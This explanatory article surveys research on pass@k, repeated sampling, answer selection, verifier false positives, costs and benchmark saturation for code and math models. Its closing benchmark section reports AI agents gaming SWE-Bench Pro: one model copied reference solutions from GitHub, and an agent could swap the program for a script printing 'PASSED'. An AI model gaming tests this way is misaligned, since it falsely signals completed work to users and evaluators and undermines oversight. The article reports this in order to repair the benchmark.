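If the coverage law held exactly, the share of solved problems would reach 100% with enough samples. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) points out that the true limit is the share of problems with a success rate above zero. That share is hard to measure because a very low success rate can look like zero. In the data from Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct produced no correct program in 10,000 samples for 87 of 140 CodeContests problems. Some of those success rates may be zero and others just very low. At a success rate of one in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 samples include no correct program, but a million samples would almost certainly include at least one.

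The formula for a single problem also assumes that the attempts are independent. Separate draws from the same prompt should be independent, and Bay and Yearick report that the dependence between attempts at the same problem is close to zero. Attempts that share a long opening or build on earlier attempts would need a different formula.

Pooling results from different problems makes attempts look correlated even when the attempts at each problem are independent, because one success suggests the problem is easy, so the next attempt is likely to succeed too. For the three HumanEval examples, this correlation is 0.66. It reflects the same mix of difficulties that keeps coverage below the curve for equally hard problems.

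An evaluation with one sample per problem cannot determine pass@2. Suppose half the samples succeed. Every problem might have a success rate of 0.5, in which case pass@2 is 75%. Or the model might always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, in which case pass@2 is 50%. Telling these cases apart takes a second sample per problem, no matter how many problems the evaluation includes.

Singh and Singh (2026) generalize this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. The success counts from n samples per problem determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success rates p, which are the averages of p, p², ..., p^n. Pass@k is the average of a polynomial of degree k in p, so the counts determine it up to k = n but, outside special cases, no further, even with unlimited problems. For n = 64, they construct a distribution with finitely many success rates that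 gives exactly the same counts as the even spread. The failure rate under this distribution eventually falls exponentially with k, whereas under the even spread it falls as 1/(k + 1).

Singh and Singh took four sets of results from Brown and colleagues and calculated the range of failure rates at k = 1,000 that the counts would allow if only 16 samples had been drawn per problem. The highest possible rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the set. With 64 samples, the range narrowed to about 3% on MATH and almost disappeared on GSM8K, where a single very hard problem accounted for all the expected failures. Forecasts for more samples than were drawn can therefore be accurate, but they depend on assumptions about very hard problems that the counts may not be enough to test.

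### How training changes the curve

Codex-S is Codex with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked solutions. Its average lead over Codex across model sizes grew from 6.5 percentage points at pass@1 to 15.1 at pass@100. The 12-billion-parameter Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 77.5% with 100. At 100 samples, it led Codex of the same size by about five points, so the smaller models' average lead must have been more than 15.1 points.

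Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning has the same effect. In this training, a model attempts each problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training makes the correct ones more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and math questions, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine points at k = 128. The pattern was similar on code and on math questions with images.

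Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions more reliably but does not give it new ones. On the AIME 2024 math competition, the starting model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. It also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, although that test used only two problems. But a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its starting model across the whole range of sample counts.

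According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026), Wen and colleagues replied that reinforcement learning makes the reasoning more valid, an improvement that pass@k misses when it checks only final answers. Liu and colleagues argued that longer training on more varied tasks does extend what a model can solve.

Yang tested whether the crossings were real. The estimates at neighboring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. To pass Yang's test, a model must show both a lead over its starting model at small k and a deficit at larger k, based on evidence from the whole curve at once. Yang tested nine public models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one passed, and it no longer did after a correction for running many tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. The curves for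 all four visibly crossed those of their starting models, but three failed the test even before the correction. With about 1,000 problems, the test often misses small losses, so a failure does not show that there was no crossing.

The token limit also affects whether a crossing appears, because starting models tend to write longer answers and an answer cut off at the limit counts as wrong. For one trained model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, there was no crossing at a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000. Yang then used the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training set, with 128 samples per problem.

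| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

The narrowing therefore occurs in only some models, and it is small here. It is also the net result of losses and gains. Each of the two smaller models failed in all 128 samples on 33 problems that its starting model had solved at least once, but solved about a dozen that the starting model had not. On the lost problems, more than half of the trained models' answers were the same wrong answer.

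*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes this trade-off to continued training on problems the model can already solve with enough samples. Training typically makes eight attempts at a problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate 256 samples would solve the problem almost every time. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model on the solutions it already produces most often. In one run, continuing from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the training set raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

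During ordinary training, the model began to solve some problems that it had previously failed in all 256 samples, but it stopped solving a larger number. The newly solved problems are imperfect evidence of new ability, because a model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts gave more convincing evidence, since it raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

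A second experiment by Yang compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning most directly. Starting from one 1.5-billion-parameter math model, Yang trained four versions with reinforcement learning and one on reference solutions, then tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 samples. The reinforcement-learning versions fell behind the starting model at around 200 samples and trailed it by 10 to 17 problems at 4,096. Those final gaps are within the margin of error, though for one version the full curve supported the finding that it fell behind. The supervised version gained less with one sample (12 points, against 23 for one of the others) but was still 24 problems ahead of the starting model at 4,096. Like Codex-S, it was trained on solutions it had not generated, which may be why its gains lasted.

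Yang's experiment also shows that forecasts far beyond the number of samples drawn can be unreliable. Before drawing the extra samples, Yang used 256 samples per problem to predict the results at k = 4,096. The predictions had the wrong sign for the supervised version and one other, although their wide error ranges included the measured values.

Reinforcement learning can also give more weight to hard problems. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, note that a standard method weights each problem by p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate, so problems it solves half the time get the most weight. Changing the weight to p(1 − p)^α moves the peak to a success rate of 1/(1 + α), or one in three for α = 2. In their experiments, concentrating the weight on problems with success rates between 0.25 and 0.4 gave the highest pass@100. A method that adjusts the weights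 during training beat the best fixed weights at every k they tested on a set of recent programming problems. These comparisons were with other reinforcement-learning methods, so they don't show whether such training can stay ahead of the starting model at thousands of samples.

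## Picking a correct sample, and what the samples cost

Pass@k in effect assumes an oracle that always recognizes a correct sample. A programmer who asks an autocomplete tool for a function has no oracle, often has no tests, and wants only one suggestion. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how many problems Codex solves when a simple rule picks one of the samples it generates.

### Choosing by probability or by public tests

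The best rule tested on HumanEval picks the sample whose tokens have the highest average log-probability under the model. With 100 samples from the 12-billion-parameter Codex-S, this rule solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 77.5% for an oracle. A single sample solved 37.7%, but only 32.2% at temperature 0.8, the setting used for the batch. Ranking therefore gains about 12 points over a random pick from the batch, and an oracle would gain about 45.

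Ranking samples by the sum of their tokens' log-probabilities instead of the average can do slightly worse than picking at random, probably because a sum penalizes length. A 10-token program whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has a sum of −2.2 and an average of −0.22. A 40-token program whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a sum of −4.2 and an average of −0.11, so it ranks below the short program by sum despite its higher average.

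Chen and colleagues also trained a model, Codex-D, to write docstrings from code, and picked the sample for which Codex-D gave the original docstring the highest probability. This beat picking a sample at random but not picking the one with the highest average log-probability.

Selecting samples with tests works much better when tests are available. Each APPS problem statement includes three example inputs with their outputs. The Codex team drew 1,000 samples per problem, kept those that passed all three examples, and measured pass@1 among them.

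| APPS problems | One sample | One sample after filtering | Oracle with 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14% | 22.78% | 25.02% |
| Interview | 0.14% | 2.64% | 3.70% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 3.04% | 3.23% |

Filtering samples by three public tests reached 91% of the oracle's score on introductory problems, 71% on interview problems and 94% on competition problems. Programming contests routinely supply such tests, but many ordinary requests for code do not.

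### Why voting misses rare answers

Math questions usually have no tests to run. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH: taking the most common final answer, taking the answer scored highest by a reward model (a separate model trained to score answers), and taking a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

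Suppose 2% of a model's samples give the right answer to a question and 30% give the same wrong answer. The expected vote is 2 to 30 with 100 samples and 200 to 3,000 with 10,000, so taking more samples only makes the wrong answer more certain to win. Voting solves a problem reliably only if the correct answer is the model's most common answer. Thousands of extra samples raise coverage mostly by adding problems where the correct answer is rare.

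A reward model can pick a rare correct answer only if it scores that answer above every wrong one, and each additional sample could be a wrong answer that gets a high score by mistake. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that as the number of samples grows, the success rate of choosing the highest-scoring sample approaches the share of correct answers among samples with the highest scores, so more samples help only if the scorer is reliable at the top of its range.

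Even when a model rarely solves a problem, its correct answers can rest on valid reasoning that a better verifier could detect. The GSM8K solutions that Brown and colleagues checked by hand included 15 from five problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time. Eleven of the 15 had valid reasoning, one did not, and the other three belonged to a problem whose answer key was wrong.

### Tests that make mistakes

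Unit tests can also pass incorrect programs and fail correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had flaky tests, which can pass or fail the same program on different runs. Two of these problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference solutions sort the items, but some of the model's solutions do not, and those pass only when the items happen to come out in the expected order.

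Repeated sampling makes this problem worse. If each of 250 faulty attempts has a 2% chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass 99% of the time. However, removing the affected issues left the overall SWE-bench results similar.

Of the 122 CodeContests test problems that come with Python solutions, 35 have tests that reject at least one solution listed as correct. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but their tests accept only one. Others have test inputs that violate the problem's own rules, because a program generated them by altering valid inputs. On such problems, a model's correct solution passes only if it also happens to match the expected output.

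### The ceiling set by false positives

Rejecting correct programs mostly increases the number of samples needed, since another correct program may still pass. Accepting incorrect programs is more serious. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that it limits what sampling can achieve, however many samples are drawn.

Suppose that 10% of a model's samples for a problem are correct and pass the tests, 5% are wrong but pass, and the tests reject the remaining 85%. A user draws samples until one passes. Whenever that happens, the accepted sample is correct with probability 0.10/0.15, or two in three. With a limit of N samples, the chance of ending up with a correct one is

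(0.10/0.15) · (1 − 0.85^N),

the chance that an accepted sample is correct times the chance that at least one sample passes. Ten samples give 54% and 50 give 67%, after which more samples add practically nothing. An oracle would give 65% and 99.5%. A stronger model that solves the problem more than two times in three on its first try is therefore out of the weaker model's reach, whatever the budget. The limit applies to a user who takes any sample that passes. Someone with another way to rank the accepted samples could exceed it.

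To measure this effect, Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct only if it also passed HumanEval+, a version with many more tests. They drew at least 200 samples per problem from each model. One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also truncated each number to an integer passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the extended ones.

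The weaker a model was at a single attempt, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. For some weak models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of resampling could match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy. Most of the effect came from coding problems whose tests were poor. The pattern was similar on MBPP, another set of short Python problems.

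Iyengar reports that the false-positive rate rises with a model's strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the two studies use different denominators. Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, while the ceiling depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is correct 5% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong one is correct 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. About 22% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

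### When to stop sampling

Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each false positive, and scored a problem with no accepted program as 0. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computation. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number was at most five for all four models compared.

Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B explains why. It treats 58% of problems as easy, with an 87% success rate, and the rest as hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. An accepted program is then correct 96% of the time on easy problems but only 37% of the time on hard ones. Most easy problems are finished after one or two attempts, so later acceptances come mainly from the hard ones and are usually wrong.

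With these numbers, the best limit is two attempts if a false positive (an accepted program with a hidden bug) does as much harm as a correct program does good, and one attempt if it does twice as much. If the harm is less than about 0.6 times the good, accepted programs are worth having even on hard problems, and there is no reason to stop. The best number of attempts also varies by model. It was much higher for the Code Llama and Command families when false positives did little harm, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

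### Better verifiers

With a proof checker, selection no longer limits how many problems are solved, because the checker accepts only valid proofs. For the Lean problems in MiniF2F, every gain in coverage is therefore a gain in solved problems. But someone must first state the problem in a formal language, and that statement has to mean what the user intended.

Stronger tests raise the limit but don't remove it. In the example above, if the share of samples that are wrong but pass the tests fell from 5% to 1%, the limit would rise from 67% to 91%.

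Where neither is available, combining several unreliable verifiers can work better than using one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and language models acting as judges. Weaver gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers. It estimates their accuracy mainly from how often they agree, but also uses correct answers for about 1% of the questions. The team drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four math, science and general-knowledge benchmarks.

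| Way of choosing | Average score |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Oracle | 91.9% |

Running all the verifiers takes a lot of compute, so the team trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict their combined score. This model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut verification compute by up to 99.97%.

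These benchmarks do not include programming, and the method may not carry over to every set of questions. When Iyengar picked answers by published Weaver scores, accuracy was 86% to 93% on MATH-500 but only about 43% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions on which a single judge scored 46% to 49%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported 72.1% on a selection of GPQA questions, with a different Llama model. Weaver's estimates also assume that verifiers make independent errors, but in Iyengar's data a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

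In *CodeMonkeys*, Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet make ten attempts at each software issue in SWE-bench Verified, a set that human reviewers had screened, and write a test script with each attempt. Picking a correct attempt whenever one existed would have solved 69.8% of the issues, and picking at random would have solved 45.8%. Picking the attempt that passed the most scripts solved 53.0%. The best method kept the top three attempts and had the model write more tests to choose between them. It solved 57.4% of the issues, which achieved about half of the possible gain over picking at random. The whole run cost about $2,300, of which this last selection step took 6%.

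Iyengar's main proposal is SPLIT, a method for dividing a budget between sampling and verification. It uses a small trial on problems with known answers to estimate how often the models succeed and the verifiers err, then picks the division with the highest predicted success. On new problems, it came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

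One such rule is to submit a software agent's change only if a model judge rates it at least 50% likely to be correct. With a single attempt, this lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct changes and there was no other attempt to submit instead. With more attempts, the rule helped. A trial has to resemble the eventual task. Iyengar found that forecasts from small trials on older, weaker systems were badly wrong for newer ones.

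### What the samples cost

In 2024, Brown and colleagues made five attempts at each SWE-bench Lite issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the DeepSeek figure is coverage, which counts an issue as solved if any of the five attempts is correct, and the $10.80 excludes the cost of picking that attempt. Picking one of the five at random would have solved about 15.9%, the model's score with one attempt.

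At equal compute, the best model size depended on the task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on MATH, GSM8K and MiniF2F, but the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also counts training compute, and argues that planning for repeated sampling favors overtraining, or training a model on more data than would be best for its size if only training compute mattered.

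Those prices and models are now out of date, and a comparison from October 2026 is less favorable to cheap models. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the dollar cost of every model call, including calls that select or revise an answer. It compares five cheaper models with one answer from Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest of the five, with the average cost per problem.

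| Method | Math | Cost | Programming | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, one answer | 76.7% | $0.051 | 99% | $0.013 |
| Flash, two answers, choice by vote or public tests | 78.3% | $0.098 | 99% | $0.027 |
| Flash, three answers, Flash chooses | 86.7% | $0.176 | 96% | $0.077 |
| Flash, one answer, then self-revision | 80.0% | $0.096 | 98% | $0.017 |
| Opus 5.5, one answer | 95.0% | $0.103 | 93% | $0.028 |

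On math, generating three Flash answers and choosing one cost 71% more than a single Opus answer and solved fewer problems. On programming, Flash already beat Opus with one answer at half the price. GPT-OSS-120B, another cheaper model, rose from 91% to 97% on programming with two answers, but then cost almost twice as much as Opus. No cheaper model that did worse than Opus with one answer beat it for less money by making more attempts. The test had only 60 math and 100 programming problems, and the team ran each method once per problem, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

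How the program was chosen again made a large difference. Across the five models, Yang and colleagues had 500 sets of three programs, one for each combination of model and problem. Choosing by public tests gave 453 correct submissions, while letting the model choose gave 376, fewer than the 419 from a single answer. Much of that shortfall occurred because the model often returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437 at no extra cost.

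### Parallel attempts or longer reasoning

A model can spend more computation on a single attempt, by reasoning at greater length or revising its work, instead of making several separate attempts. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that once the easy problems are solved, each additional one often takes exponentially more parallel computation. That fits the slow growth of coverage on hard problems, but it does not show that longer reasoning will solve them. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, models kept improving as they reasoned for longer, but in another the improvement stopped and the researchers recommended parallel attempts.

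Direct comparisons do not consistently favor either more attempts or longer ones. Ehrlich and colleagues varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds of revision within each attempt. After the first few rounds, combinations with similar costs had similar coverage. Longer attempts do make selection easier, because the same budget produces fewer candidates to choose among.

In the Flash results for math, self-revision solved just one more problem out of 60 than two parallel answers did, at about the same cost. But on tasks that required operating apps, having Flash review its progress every two steps lowered its success rate from 48.7% to 34.4%. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 131,072 tokens for a single math or programming answer, and the models could run their programs on the public tests before submitting. A single attempt in 2026 can therefore include much of the checking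 that took many samples in 2021.

Parallel attempts can also use fewer tokens if software abandons the unpromising ones early. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tests a method that predicts, before a coding agent finishes, whether it will succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, the method matched the best existing one that selects attempts without running the code, using 15.3% of the tokens with one model and 74.2% with another.

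### Where the benchmarks stand

SWE-bench, like HumanEval, has become too easy for frontier models. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), SWE-bench Verified can no longer measure frontier capability because leading systems have saturated it and may have trained on its older issues.

Its intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro, had 731 public tasks, and the team had to repair or remove 480 of them. In 141 tasks, the tests required something the instructions didn't mention, and in 34 the tests were too weak. Agents could also pass without solving the task. One frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to solve, and it passed only 237 of those once the team blocked access to the site. In the old setup, an agent could also replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". The new version grades each change in a clean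 environment.

On the 642 tasks that remain, Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% and the weakest of the 11 systems they tested solved 87.2%. Scores varied more on a subset of 51 hard tasks, from 52.9% to 98.0%. Opus 5 left only four of the 642 tasks unsolved, so additional attempts could raise its score by at most 0.6 percentage points.
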